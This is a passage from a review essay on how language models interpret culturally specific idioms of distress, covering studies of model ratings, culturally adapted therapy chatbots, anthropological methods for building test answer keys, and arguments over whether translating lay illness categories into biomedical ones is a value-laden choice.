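Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026), in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, tested whether models judge distress as a writer's own community would. They took 1,198 posts from six Reddit forums, one each for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers. For each post, they sought ratings from four members of the group, who knew which forum it came from, and four outsiders, who did not. In all, 321 people made 9,587 judgements, rating the writer's distress as none, mild, or moderate or greater. The researchers statistically combined these into one insider rating and one outsider rating for each post.

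The two ratings agreed only moderately on severity, with a kappa of 0.44. Yet individual insiders matched their community's combined rating on whether there was any distress 82.3 per cent of the time, and outsiders matched it 80.5 per cent of the time. So membership made little difference on average, and much of the disagreement must reflect how hard the posts were to judge.

Differences were larger among 240 posts that the researchers had drawn without first searching for signs of distress. Fathers saw distress in other fathers' posts more often than outsiders did. Outsiders judged that veterans were seeking support 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 62.7 per cent when veterans were judging. The veterans' result is based on only 40 posts and narrowly misses statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. Still, it fits earlier findings about self-reliance among veterans,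 who may describe a difficulty without wanting anyone to solve it.

The researchers then compared several models' ratings with the insiders'. They report the open models by family, so the entries for these models in this table are either for versions trained to reason before answering or averages over several versions.

| Who rated the posts | Higher than insiders | Lower than insiders |
|---|---|---|
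| Human outsiders | 18% | 19% |
| Olmo-3 | 42% | 4% |
| Ministral-3 | 33% | 7% |
| Qwen3 | 23% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9.6% | 33.7% |

The open models and Gemini tended to exaggerate distress, while Claude Opus 4 more often underrated it. GPT-5's errors were about as balanced as those of human outsiders, although it also exaggerated distress when the insiders saw little or none. Telling the open models which community a post came from made them exaggerate distress less but underrate it more. For the women's forum, the share of posts in which they underrated distress rose from 8 to 17 per cent.

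Aquilina and colleagues conclude that models cannot simply replace a community's judgement, but their results are somewhat more favourable to the models than this suggests. On a score averaged over the three levels of severity, where 1 is a perfect match with the insiders' combined rating, GPT-5 reached 0.615 and the typical insider 0.567. The best models therefore matched the community about as well as one of its members would. The danger is in models that err mostly in one direction, because a service that used them would repeat the same mistake with thousands of people.

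The study is less informative about illness categories. All the raters lived in the United States, spoke English and used the same three levels. The researchers could therefore detect that veterans and outsiders set the boundaries between levels differently, but not that they divide illness into different kinds. General distress is also the feature that local concepts of illness most reliably share, as Kohrt and colleagues found. If raters from several countries had to name what was wrong with the writer, they would probably disagree much more.

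### Therapy texts adapted by a model and by a psychologist

Models can help adapt a treatment as well as judge who needs one. Demetry, Carlbring and Andersson (2026), in *Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques*, used two Swedish texts from cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. One explained how to face feared situations and the other how to notice automatic thoughts. Following the same framework for cultural adaptation, AI systems and a Syrian psychologist working in Sweden each translated both texts into Arabic and adapted them, which took the psychologist four and a half hours.

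The researchers then asked 128 Arabic speakers, almost all of them in Sweden, Denmark or Germany, to rate two texts each without knowing who had adapted them. Scores for cultural relevance could range from 5 to 25. For the first text that people read, the AI versions averaged 18.5 and the psychologist's 16.4, a statistically significant difference. For the second text, there was no real difference (18.2 and 17.9). Acceptability ratings did not differ significantly either time.

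The AI's advantage disappeared on the second reading, and only one psychologist took part, so the experiment is weak evidence that AI adapts therapy better than psychologists do. It better supports the more modest conclusion that AI can quickly produce a version that readers find about as relevant as a specialist's. That would help clinics that cannot afford a specialist. But the raters were not patients, and about a third were born in Europe, so their ratings may not predict how a newly arrived refugee with panic attacks would respond.

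The ratings also cannot show whether the texts match how readers explain illness. One questionnaire item covers whether the text includes concepts the cultural group shares, such as cultural expressions of depression and anxiety. A text can score well on this item by describing anxiety in familiar Arabic phrases. A reader who blames her fear on the evil eye might recognise every phrase and still think the exercise treats the wrong problem.

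High ratings have some value, because people are unlikely to finish a treatment they find alien. The ratings are much weaker evidence that the treatment's author has understood the illness or that the treatment works, since some patients at the Taiwanese shrine were satisfied even though they had got worse.

### What builders of African chatbots adapt

Developers who adapt a chatbot to a culture usually change its language, tone and values. *AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots in Africa* (Lebese and Tsibolane, 2026) reviewed 52 studies of mental health chatbots from around the world and found only one in an African setting. About a quarter of the studies adapted the chatbot to a culture, and most of the others only translated it or used English alone. The share that is adapted may be lower among chatbots in general, because the review's search terms favoured studies that mentioned cultural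 adaptation, Africa, the global South or scarce resources.

In their review, Lebese and Tsibolane recognise that African idioms of distress do not match Western psychiatric categories neatly. They recommend chatbots that reflect African values and "collective idioms", understand African languages, run on cheap phones with poor connections, work with local health services and protect privacy. The idioms come closest to illness categories, but Lebese and Tsibolane expect them to increase users' engagement and trust. They do not suggest that a chatbot should use the idioms to work out what is wrong or what would help.

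In *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue*, Forane, Ezugwu and colleagues (2026) built a South African chatbot that combines cognitive behavioural therapy with Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy that defines a person through relations with others. The chatbot asks how a client's family might see the situation, whereas a therapist using the standard method might ask what evidence supports a gloomy thought. It may also suggest prayer or time with the community, in place of the exercise or hobby that the standard method suggests.

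To train the chatbot, Forane and colleagues started with an existing collection of artificial therapy conversations in English and selected 5,711 exchanges. An older OpenAI model then rewrote the counsellor's side in five steps:

1. It added Ubuntu principles.
2. It simplified the English.
3. It replaced clinical terms such as "depression" and "anxiety" with descriptions of how the person feels, such as "tired" or "discouraged".
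4. It added Bible verses to some replies.
5. It added African proverbs to some replies, from a list of 100.

The third step turns clinical language into everyday language, the reverse of the rewriting that Singh and colleagues tested. Forane and colleagues hope this will reduce the stigma that keeps many people from seeking help. The step changes the name of the problem but not the category, because the chatbot still aims to relieve depression and anxiety with the same two techniques. It also removes the kind of clinical term that Shahnawaz and colleagues think helped women in Lahore. A person whose family calls her lazy might welcome a medical name for her tiredness, but someone who fears that neighbours will call him mad might prefer never to hear one.

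In the fourth step, Forane and colleagues infer that a client is probably Christian because most South Africans are. Kleinman and Benson warned clinicians against this kind of inference from nationality. Although it is true on average, a Muslim or a traditional healer could find the verses alienating. Clinical psychologists reviewed the chatbot's work, but it has had no trial with users, so there is no evidence yet of how either would react.

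The researchers left the client's side of the conversations unchanged, so the artificial clients still describe their troubles as they did in the original English collection, which was designed around the negative thoughts that cognitive behavioural therapy treats. The chatbot learned to answer these clients with proverbs and plainer words, but it had no examples of a client who believes that thinking too much about a debt has put pressure on her heart, or of a counsellor who knows what to ask her next.

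## How to test a model without assuming biomedical categories

Most tests of how language models handle illness and distress score answers against a biomedical key. Shivaprakash and colleagues checked whether groups of Indian phrases matched four psychiatric mood states, and Sakai and colleagues let models choose only from a list of DSM-5 symptoms. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, uses criteria that physicians wrote. With a key like this, a model can get full marks for turning *kufungisisa* into "depression" and may lose marks for answering as a Shona speaker would.

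A fairer test needs an answer key from people who use the category themselves. Anthropologists have methods for building one, and researchers have used them to study illness in Guatemala, Bangladesh and Sierra Leone. Nobody appears to have used the full sequence of methods to test a language model on a lay illness category, but it is fairly clear how a test for *kufungisisa* would work.

### Free listing and pile sorting

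In free listing, an interviewer asks an open question and writes down everything the person names. Here the interviewer might ask a few dozen people, one at a time and in Shona, "What makes people think too much?", "What does it do to them?" and "What helps?" In *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh*, Sibley, Hruschka and colleagues (2009) began with free listing among 80 women and birth attendants to learn how they recognise dangerous bleeding after childbirth. The researchers kept every term that at least 20 per cent of the informants without professional training had named, and added some biomedical terms.

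Free lists need careful interpretation. *Information Retrieval during Free Listing Is Biased by Memory*, a study of medicinal plants in a Brazilian community, found that recent use affects the order in which people name things, so order is a poor guide to importance. For example, a woman who has just paid off a loan may name debt first. People can also leave out obvious items. In *Socio-Ecological Factors That Influence Infant and Young Child Nutrition in Kiribati*, breast milk did not emerge from the lists as a prominent food for young children, and the researchers had to add it.

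Published research can help catch such gaps. *Thinking Too Much* (Backe, Bosire and colleagues, 2021) reviews 60 works on the idiom in sub-Saharan Africa, 15 of them with people from Zimbabwe. Reported causes include ancestral spirits, bewitchment, the death of a partner, an HIV diagnosis and lack of money, and in Zimbabwe the thinking may lead to *moyo unorwadza*, a painful heart. Some Kenyans speak instead of a tired heart, and Somali refugees in Norway mentioned being a bad Muslim as a cause. The Kenyan and Somali details would make good wrong answers if Shona speakers reject them, because a model with only a vague idea of "thinking too much" in Africa would probably accept them.

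Pile sorting shows which of the listed items belong together. Horn and colleagues wrote their 30 signs of distress on cards and asked each informant which signs they saw often, sometimes and rarely. The interviewer drew one card at random from the "often" pile, asked which other signs tended to occur in the same person, and then asked what people call that combination. The researchers calculated how often informants had grouped each pair of signs. They then drew a map that placed frequently grouped signs close together, and turned the clusters into short case descriptions to discuss with 55 people.

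A model could sort the same cards. If Shona speakers put the painful heart with debts and quarrels while the model put it with breathlessness and chest pain, the difference would show in the map. But the method does not suit everyone. In *Status determinants, social incongruity and economic transition*, a researcher working with the Tsimane' of Bolivia dropped pile sorting after a pilot because many people could not read and pictures alone did not convey the items.

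### Questions about cause, course and remedy

Sibley and colleagues turned their terms into questions by putting them into fixed sentences, such as "x is a cause of y" or "x is a treatment for y". This gave 234 yes/no questions, which they asked in random order. Questions about *kufungisisa* might include:

- Can a debt cause *kufungisisa*?
- Can *kufungisisa* cause a painful heart?
- Can a painful heart cause *kufungisisa*?
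- Does *kufungisisa* usually pass once the trouble behind it is over?
- If an ancestor's spirit is the cause, should the family see a healer?

The second and third questions use the same terms but swap cause and effect, so they test whether a model can tell the two apart. The distance between two embeddings cannot show this. The word "can" also matters because Backe and colleagues found that people rarely blame the thinking on a single cause, and neighbours who disagree about what is troubling one woman may still agree about what could be troubling her.

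Researchers then ask local people and the model the same questions. The model should answer in both Shona and English, because its answers may depend on the language. *MAKIEval* (2025) measured the overlap between the cultural items, such as foods, that models named in different languages, and three larger models scored only about 0.2. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that models often knew more about China, India and Japan than about Germany or Spain, although they did poorly in Chinese and Hindi. A model that does well in English and badly in Shona may therefore know the category but have trouble with the language, though it would still serve people who write in Shona badly.

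The Bangladeshi answers show why the choice of informants matters. Sibley and colleagues compared 14 professionally trained attendants, 37 traditional attendants and 98 lay women. The table gives the share of each group that answered yes. *Alga batas* are malevolent spirits, and a "big" doctor is one with formal medical training.

| Question | Trained attendants | Traditional attendants | Lay women |
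|---|---|---|---|
| Do *alga batas* cause life-threatening bleeding? | 0% | 78% | 84% |
| If they cause the bleeding, does the family go to a traditional healer? | 29% | 73% | 96% |
| If they cause the bleeding, does the family go to a "big" doctor? | 86% | 38% | 23% |

The researchers worked out the local answers without the trained attendants, then compared the attendants with the other groups. A test for *kufungisisa* should do the same with psychiatrists and nurses.

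However, the trained attendants differed significantly from the lay women on only 20 of the 234 questions. A model that answered exactly like a midwife could therefore get a respectable overall score without knowing anything about *alga batas*. Testers should report a separate score for the questions on which clinicians and local people disagree, because these show whether the model has the local category.

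### Finding the shared answers from agreement

Local people will not all give the same answers, so the tester has to work out which answers they share. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to do this from the pattern of agreement alone. The University of Manchester's *cultural consensus analysis* compares the method to recovering a test's lost answer key from the answers of people who know the subject.

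The model of Romney and colleagues assumes that each question has one answer that is correct in the culture. Person *i* knows it with probability *D_i*, their competence, and otherwise guesses among *L* options. Two people give the same answer if both know it. If at least one of them is guessing, they still match with probability 1/*L*. So the chance that persons *i* and *j* match is

*M* = *D_i* × *D_j* + (1 − *D_i* × *D_j*) / *L*

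The researcher can observe *M* by counting matches. Solving for the product removes the effect of guessing:

*D_i* × *D_j* = (*L* × *M* − 1) / (*L* − 1)

For yes/no questions, the right-hand side is simply 2*M* − 1. Suppose three Shona speakers, Rudo, Tendai and Chipo, answer the questionnaire separately.

| Pair | Same answer | Agreement with guessing removed |
|---|---|---|
| Rudo and Tendai | 78% | 0.56 |
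| Rudo and Chipo | 70% | 0.40 |
| Tendai and Chipo | 67.5% | 0.35 |

Multiplying Rudo's two agreements and dividing by the agreement between Tendai and Chipo gives the square of Rudo's competence. This is 0.56 × 0.40 / 0.35 = 0.64, so her competence is 0.8. Tendai's is 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7, and Chipo's is 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5. As a check, 0.7 × 0.5 gives the 0.35 in the last row. With more people, there are more pairs than unknowns and no exact solution, so a computer finds the competences that fit best.

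Now a language model answers the same questions and matches Rudo on 58 per cent of them, Tendai on 57 and Chipo on 55, which gives agreements of 0.16, 0.14 and 0.10. Dividing each agreement by the person's competence gives 0.2 every time. The model gives the same answer as each person more than half the time, but on this estimate it represents only a fifth of what they share. The questionnaire has to be long for this score to be reliable. With only 50 questions, a model that guessed every answer could easily reach an agreement of 0.16 with one person by chance.

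The competences also determine how much each person's answer counts. If Rudo says yes to a question while Tendai and Chipo, who are both less competent than she is, say no, the probability that the shared answer is "no" is about 65 per cent, assuming both answers were equally likely beforehand.

Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students and 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions whose answers the researchers could look up. Competence estimated only from agreement among the students correlated at 0.93 with competence calculated from the real answers, and the method recovered every answer but one. The exception was a question about the star of *Spartacus*, because most students wrongly believed his name was Burton.

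Speakers can agree on something false. This is less of a problem for an illness category, because what speakers share about *kufungisisa* is a large part of what the word means. But they can still be wrong about whether a remedy works.

The samples can be small. For yes/no questions, Romney and colleagues calculated that nine people with an average competence of 0.7 are enough to determine at least 95 per cent of the answers with 99 per cent confidence. If the average competence is 0.5, it takes 23 people.

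### Checking that people share one set of answers

These calculations mean little if the informants do not share a set of answers. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which looks for the fewest underlying patterns, or factors, that would account for who agrees with whom. If the informants share one set of answers, a single factor should account for most of the agreement. The usual rule is that the first factor must be at least three times as large as the second, and every informant must be positively related to it.

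Romney and colleagues applied the check to Weller's interviews in a Guatemalan town, where people classified 27 diseases. When 24 people said which diseases were contagious, the first factor accounted for 69 per cent of the variation and the second for 8. Their average competence was 0.82. When 23 people said which diseases needed hot or cold medicines, the first two factors accounted for 23 and 20 per cent, and 11 people were negatively related to the first. The researchers retested the other 12 separately, in case they formed a culture of their own, but their answers still failed the check.

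So these people did not share beliefs about which diseases needed hot or cold medicines. A tester who took the answers from a textbook on hot and cold remedies would have marked many of them wrong about their own culture and given a high score to any model trained on the textbook.

If the data fail the check, the tester can look for groups whose members share their own set of answers. *When there is more than one answer key* (Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues, 2008) reports two such sets in Matlab, one associated with traditional birth attendants and the other with professionally trained ones. For *kufungisisa*, churchgoers who reject ancestral spirits might have their own set. The tester could then score the model against each set and see which group's answers it gives by default.

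Sometimes no group shares an answer key, as Horn and colleagues found for milder distress in Sierra Leone. A competent model should then say that people disagree. A group can also pass the check for a shared key and still disagree on some questions. The lay women and traditional attendants passed easily, with a first factor more than five times as large as the second, but they were divided on whether clotted blood in the womb was a sign of normal bleeding.

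### Paired cases for competent use

A model could answer questions about a local illness category correctly and still fail to use the category when someone describes her own trouble. To test this, a researcher can write pairs of cases that differ in one detail, chosen so that the local category and the biomedical diagnosis imply different next steps. For example, one invented case could describe a woman in Harare who has slept badly for three weeks, has a painful heart and cannot stop thinking.

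| Added detail | Next step from the diagnosis | Next step from *kufungisisa* |
|---|---|---|
| It began when her brother-in-law demanded repayment of a loan | Assess her for depression | Settle the debt, perhaps with relatives as go-betweens |
| It began when she dreamed of her late father, whose memorial ceremony the family never held | Assess her for depression | Ask elders or a healer about her father's spirit |
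| It began with the loan, and she now has trembling hands and is losing weight | Test her thyroid as well | Settle the debt |

The last column is a guess until Shona speakers read the cases and say what the family should do. The first two rows test whether a model uses the local category, because the diagnosis gives no reason to treat them differently. A model that just translates the complaint into depression will give much the same reply to both. The first and third rows test whether a model that takes the debt into account also identifies a possible thyroid disorder. A model should get credit for a pair only if it answers both cases correctly. Otherwise, a model that always recommends a healer would get credit for half the cases.

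Some pairs should test whether the model applies the category too widely. In the case studies Backe and colleagues collected, "thinking a lot" among the Khwe ranges from a few hours of worry to lasting hopelessness with thoughts of suicide. For example, a student who thinks a lot the night before an exam may only need sleep.

The wording of the question also matters. "What would her family think they should do next?" tests whether a model can represent the family's beliefs, whereas "What should she do?" is a request for advice. A woman in Matlab who is bleeding heavily needs a doctor even if everyone around her blames *alga batas*. That her family would send for a healer is a correct answer to the first question, but recommending a healer in answer to the second would be dangerous.

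### Unprompted replies for default framing

To find out which categories a model uses by default, a tester has to avoid suggesting any. Shona speakers could write the messages they would send to a chatbot when troubled, and the tester would give them to the model without further instructions. Shona-speaking coders would then record whether each reply explained the trouble in local terms, offered a diagnosis, did both, or asked what the writer thought was wrong. There is no correct proportion of each, but the tester could ask the writers which replies they would have preferred.

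Some messages should contain the word *kufungisisa* and others only a description, because one local word can change a model's answers. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. When they asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, it answered orange, but when they specified pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. Across seven models, stating where the user lived usually improved the choice of a locally suitable answer by more than 10 percentage points. Putting an unrelated local word, such as the name of a dish, in front of the question instead produced much of the same improvement.

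The main comparison in that study is between English questions that mention a country and questions in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali that don't. Some of the gap may therefore reflect weaker skills in those languages. A test of default framing should keep the language the same and vary only the instruction.

A model can do well on the paired cases and still not use the category by default. For example, it might get 70 per cent of the pairs right when asked what the family would think, but open 95 of 100 unprompted replies with depression or anxiety. Such a model needs different instructions or further training in when to use the category, whereas a model that failed the pairs would have to learn the category first.

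Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) observed a similar gap with units of measurement in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*. They gave models conversations with hints about where the user lived, such as a thermometer bought from the French shop Fnac, then showed a picture and asked for a measurement such as temperature. After one or two hints, the models almost always identified the user's country, but they used that country's units much less reliably. When the researchers told them to work out the user's background before answering, most of the gap disappeared in the larger models. A tester could try the same with illness by telling the model to work out how the writer understands her trouble before replying.

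Illness categories are much harder for a model than degrees Celsius, but models can also fail to apply social norms they know. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B recognised a taboo when asked but failed to respect it in more than 48 per cent of cases. *AdaCultureSafe* (2026) found almost no correlation between what models knew about a culture and how respectfully they answered. However, the models scored over 80 per cent on nearly all the knowledge tests, and having so few wrong answers makes a correlation hard to detect.

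Contradicting a model's knowledge is another way to test whether the model relies on it. *The Culture Within* (2026) tests models with false statements about a country's norms. A tester could add "Shona people say this comes from eating cold food" to a case and see whether the model's advice changes.

### Who may speak for a community

Horn and colleagues asked people whom they consulted about a troubled neighbour, then recruited those named, except professionals. This finds knowledgeable informants, but respected elders may describe how things ought to be rather than how they are. Sibley and colleagues drew the lay women in their first sample at random from lists of local residents, which gives ordinary people a better chance of inclusion. A test for *kufungisisa* would need enough women to analyse their answers separately, because many women in the studies that Backe and colleagues reviewed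 connected the thinking with mistreatment by husbands or in-laws, which men might not list as a cause.

The word "competence" also implies a value judgement. In the consensus model, it measures how closely a person agrees with the others, so someone who has thought hard about spirits and rejected them gets a low score, and her answers count for less in the answer key. Romney and colleagues intended the model for shared knowledge and warned against using it for personal preferences. Testers should publish the minority answers along with the key. They should also collect new answers every few years, because an old key would be a static measure of culture. Backe and colleagues report that anthropologists criticize psychiatrists for turning idioms of distress into such measures.

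A stereotype can also get the highest score, because the answer key contains the most widely shared answers. A model that always recites the custom could score 1.0, while Rudo, who has lived with the category all her life, scores 0.8. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) describes language models' tendency to portray non-Western cultures with less complexity. Testers could look for this tendency by having the model answer as a dozen different Shona speakers and checking whether its answers vary as much as those of real people.

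Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied consensus theory to ten language models and to World Values Survey respondents in ten countries. On religious values in the more ethnically diverse countries, the models' shared answers matched the people's on every question, but the models agreed with one another more than the people did. On science and technology, the models again agreed with one another more than people did, but their shared answers matched people's on fewer than half the questions. Pothugunta and Lalor warn that a model's high "competence" in this analysis means closeness to the majority, not better knowledge.

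Pothugunta and Lalor obtained 60 sets of answers by giving each of ten models six prompts. The consensus model requires independent informants, but these answers are not independent, because all six from GPT-4o come from the same training and five of the ten models belong to the Qwen family. Some of the agreement among the answers therefore comes from these shared origins. Pothugunta and Lalor also analysed the models and people together to estimate competence. This does little harm in a large national survey, but in a study of 20 Shona speakers, 60 sets of model answers would largely determine the answer key. It is safer to work out the key from people alone and then treat each model as a single informant. Repeated answers can still show how consistent the model is.

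### Published items and restricted knowledge

A model may also have seen the answers in training. *"Thinking a Lot" Among the Khwe of South Africa* notes that the DSM-5 has an entry on *kufungisisa*, so a model that defines the term well may only be repeating the manual. Researchers could reduce this problem by using new free lists and cases and keeping them private. Cheng and colleagues wrote new questions on Chinese medicine and found that Kimi K2 had probably seen some of the old ones. A test for *kufungisisa* could also compare a model's answers to old and new questions.

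If the tester keeps the cases private, other researchers cannot check them and Shona speakers cannot object to them. Privacy is also hard to maintain with a commercial model. Every question passes through the developer's computers, so the tester would need an agreement that the developer will not keep the questions or train on them. One compromise is to publish some of the cases and let a committee of Shona speakers inspect the rest.

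Consent is more difficult when the knowledge is sacred or belongs to a group. Horn and colleagues read informants an explanation of the study, obtained verbal consent and steered conversations away from the informants' own troubles. These steps protect the informant, but a healer's daughter who agrees to an interview may have no right to disclose what her father says to a spirit. Once his words are in a model's training data, nobody can reliably remove them. Interviewers should therefore explain that the answers will go to a language model, and ask both the informant and those responsible for the knowledge what must be left out.

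Most of the test doesn't require details of rituals. The tester needs to know that the family would consult a healer about the father's spirit, but not what the healer would do. If a case involves a restricted ritual, the answer key should reflect the restriction. A competent speaker might reply that this is for the healer to say, and a model that describes the ritual in full should lose marks.

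## Whether translating into biomedical categories is a choice of values

Tests can show which illness categories a model uses by default, but not which ones it ought to use. Many doctors would call biomedicine the obvious default, because its treatments have passed trials and its diagnoses help to predict what happens to patients. Critics reply that a developer whose model translates every complaint into biomedicine has made a judgement about what matters in illness, perhaps without noticing. Their argument has three premises:

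1. An illness category fixes which facts count, who is responsible, what help is fitting and whose word people trust.
2. Evidence alone does not settle which category should serve a given purpose.
3. A model that has no instructions on the matter must still answer in some category.

If these are true, a model's default framing embodies a judgement of value.

### What an illness category decides

Suppose the woman with *qì dǔ* writes, "I have had *qì dǔ* since my sister's funeral and my chest is tight. What should I do?" Her doctor might diagnose panic disorder, she blames blocked *qì*, and an aunt might think that the dead sister's spirit is unhappy with the funeral.

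| | Panic disorder | *Qì dǔ* | An unhappy spirit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that count | How often the attacks come and how long they last | What she has held in since the funeral | Which rites the family left out |
| Who has to act | The woman and her therapist | The woman and whoever will listen to her | The whole family |
| Fitting help | Therapy or medication | Letting the feeling out, perhaps with herbs | A ceremony |
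| Whose word people trust | A clinician's | Her own, or a practitioner's of Chinese medicine | An elder's or a healer's |

The table is a simplification, and "fixes" is too strong a word for what categories do. A category does not always dictate the treatment or settle who is to blame. The Cantonese patient in Massachusetts took antidepressants for a wind disorder, and young Chinese people who say they are politically depressed use a psychiatric word to hold politics responsible. But a category does make some answers much easier to reach than others, and the argument depends only on that.

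### What evidence can settle

Evidence settles much of this question. A heart tracing and a blood test can show whether the woman is having a heart attack, whatever anyone believes about *qì*. Biomedicine serves her best if she wants to know whether she is in danger tonight. *Qì dǔ* will probably work better for helping her mother understand how she feels, and one could check that by watching the two of them talk.

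So the second premise is wrong as it stands, but the argument still works once it is corrected. Evidence often settles which category serves a purpose someone has already chosen, but it cannot settle which of two competing purposes a reply should serve first.

Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, similarly separates constructing a medical problem, in which people decide what matters and which outcomes to aim for, from solving it. Values enter the first stage openly, while the second is largely a matter of accuracy and results. He sees nothing suspect in using an AI tool to detect a category once people have constructed it.

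When a user's question makes her purpose clear, as "Is it my heart?" does, choosing whether to translate into biomedical categories takes only a factual guess about what she wants. "I have been feeling *qì dǔ*" could fit several purposes, so someone also has to make a value judgment about which wrong guess would be worse.

The third premise also applies when a model asks a question instead of answering. "Does the pain spread to your arm?" and "What have you been keeping to yourself?" belong to different illness categories. "What do you think brought this on?" is closer to neutral, though it still puts her explanation ahead of any advice.

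A model can default to biomedical categories without anybody having chosen them, because the default can arise from the training text and from the habits of the people who compared answers. It still favours biomedicine, just as a road without a pavement favours drivers even if its planner never thought about pedestrians. A developer who knows about the default and can change it is making a decision by leaving it alone.

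### Inductive risk

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements as scientists. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be surer that a drug is not toxic than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

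It applies directly to the tight chest. Let *p* be the probability that the woman has a dangerous heart problem, *M* the cost of missing it and *F* the cost of sending her to hospital for nothing. Sending her is the better choice when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing the problem is 99 times as bad as a wasted trip, she should go whenever the probability is above 1 per cent. If it is only 19 times as bad, the threshold is 5 per cent. Two doctors who both put the probability at 3 per cent can therefore give her opposite advice even if they agree on all the medical facts. The cost of a wasted trip also varies, since an ambulance may be free for one woman and cost another a month's wages.

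Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses and can instead report probabilities and leave the decision to others. A model could likewise tell the woman only "about 3 per cent" at two in the morning, but that answer, though honest, would not be much use to her.

Heather Douglas showed in 2000 why even this would not remove the values. In one of her cases, pathologists disagreed about which liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin showed malignant tumours. Somebody had to classify the borderline slides before anyone could calculate a risk, and an error could lead either to needless regulation or to avoidable cancers. A model makes a similar classification when it treats "tight" as a symptom or as a way of speaking about grief.

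Douglas also argues that values may affect how much evidence we demand but may not replace it. If a model's output stated that a ceremony unblocks arteries, the developer could not defend the claim by pointing out that users find it comforting.

The critics' appeal to inductive risk shows that values enter into how cautious a model should be, but not that they enter into the choice between "grief reaction" and *qì dǔ*, since both could be true of the same woman and accepting one need not be a mistake. The critics' claim that this choice involves values rests instead on competing purposes.

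### Classifications that change people

The philosopher Ian Hacking described another consequence of classifying people. Unlike tumours, people react to the labels they are given, and their reactions can change what the labels describe. Hacking called these changes looping effects. His best-known example is multiple personality, which psychiatrists had reported only rarely in the decades before 1970 but had diagnosed in thousands of people by the mid-1980s. As books and television spread the idea, patients learned how someone with the disorder behaves, and clinicians learned what to look for. The usual number of personalities per patient also rose.

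If a chatbot tells people for years that their weak nerves are depression, some of them may start to notice and report low mood more than tiredness. A later survey would then find that the diagnosis fits them well. The developer could not use that survey to justify translating "weak nerves" as depression, because the translation would have helped to produce the result. Something similar may have happened in China after psychiatrists there adopted the American categories.

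Nobody appears to have shown that chatbots have this effect. A convincing study would have to follow people for years and compare them with similar people who seldom consult a chatbot. Looping is not an argument for local categories either. In Hinton's account of khyâl attacks, fear of khyâl helps cause the attacks. A chatbot that kept agreeing with Cambodian refugees that dizziness can mean dangerous khyâl might give them more attacks.

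### The case for translation

A tight chest can be a sign of a heart attack, and a person having one may have very little time to get treatment. Two of the patients Kleinman followed up at the Taiwanese shrine had severe conditions that biomedicine could have cured. If a model discusses the flow of *qì* with a woman who is having a heart attack, it respects her beliefs, but she may die as a result. No gain in mutual understanding makes up for many such errors.

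Effective treatment often requires a biomedical diagnosis too. Pharmacies, insurers and employers generally want a recognised medical name before they provide drugs, payments or leave. Most of the depressed patients Kleinman treated in Hunan improved on antidepressants, which they would not have received with a diagnosis of weak nerves. The need is greatest where clinicians are scarce. *The humanitarian AI paradox* (van der Boor and van der Boor, 2026) reports that 75 to 85 per cent of people with severe mental disorders in low- and middle-income countries receive no care. For some of them, a chatbot that recognises depression may be the closest available substitute for a referral.

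A diagnosis can also relieve blame, since people using local explanations may blame an illness on a widow's neglect of a rite, a neighbour's witchcraft or the sufferer's being a bad Muslim. Kvaale, Haslam and Gottdiener (2013), in *The "Side Effects" of Medicalization*, pooled 28 experiments and found that biological explanations of mental disorder reduced blame but made people more pessimistic about recovery.

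Finally, the user may want a medical answer. Some of the women in Lahore valued medical terms that their families did not use. The woman with *qì dǔ* may have an aunt who can explain blocked *qì* but no doctor within reach. An answer about *qì* would then only repeat what she can learn at home. It would be condescending to assume she doesn't want a medical answer just because she wrote two words of Mandarin.

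This is a strong argument, but treatment does not always require translation. *Effect of a Primary Care–Based Psychological Intervention on Symptoms of Common Mental Disorders in Zimbabwe* (Chibanda, Weiss and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of the Friendship Bench, a programme in which lay health workers offer problem-solving therapy on a bench outside a clinic. The workers talk with patients about *kufungisisa* and help them choose a problem, such as a debt, and plan what to do about it. The trial randomised 573 people at 24 clinics in Harare. Six months later, 13.7 per cent of those who received the therapy had symptoms of depression on a standard questionnaire, compared with 49.9 per cent of those who received enhanced usual care.

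Biomedicine still influenced who entered the trial, because researchers admitted people according to their scores on the Shona Symptom Questionnaire, which earlier studies had checked against psychiatric diagnoses. But patients did not have to adopt those diagnoses to benefit, and the treatment suited their own idea that solving the problem would stop the thinking.

These points do not refute the claim that translation is value-laden, because saving a life, obtaining treatment, sparing people blame and respecting their wishes are all good values. A value-laden choice can be right, as it is when an ambulance service sends a crew to every caller with chest pain although most are not having heart attacks. Answering in terms of *qì* is just as value-laden, so a developer cannot defend either default as neutral. A developer who chooses biomedicine should be able to say which values that choice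 serves and who is harmed when it fails.

### Epistemic injustice and Hummel's reply

Some critics go further and say that translation wrongs the patient. They draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who defined epistemic injustice as "a wrong done to someone specifically in their capacity as a knower". White and colleagues apply the two kinds of injustice she described to how people talk about distress. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice makes a listener believe someone less than they should, as when police officers disbelieve a man because he is black. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people lack a shared concept for what has happened to someone, as when a woman was harassed at work before there was a concept of sexual harassment.

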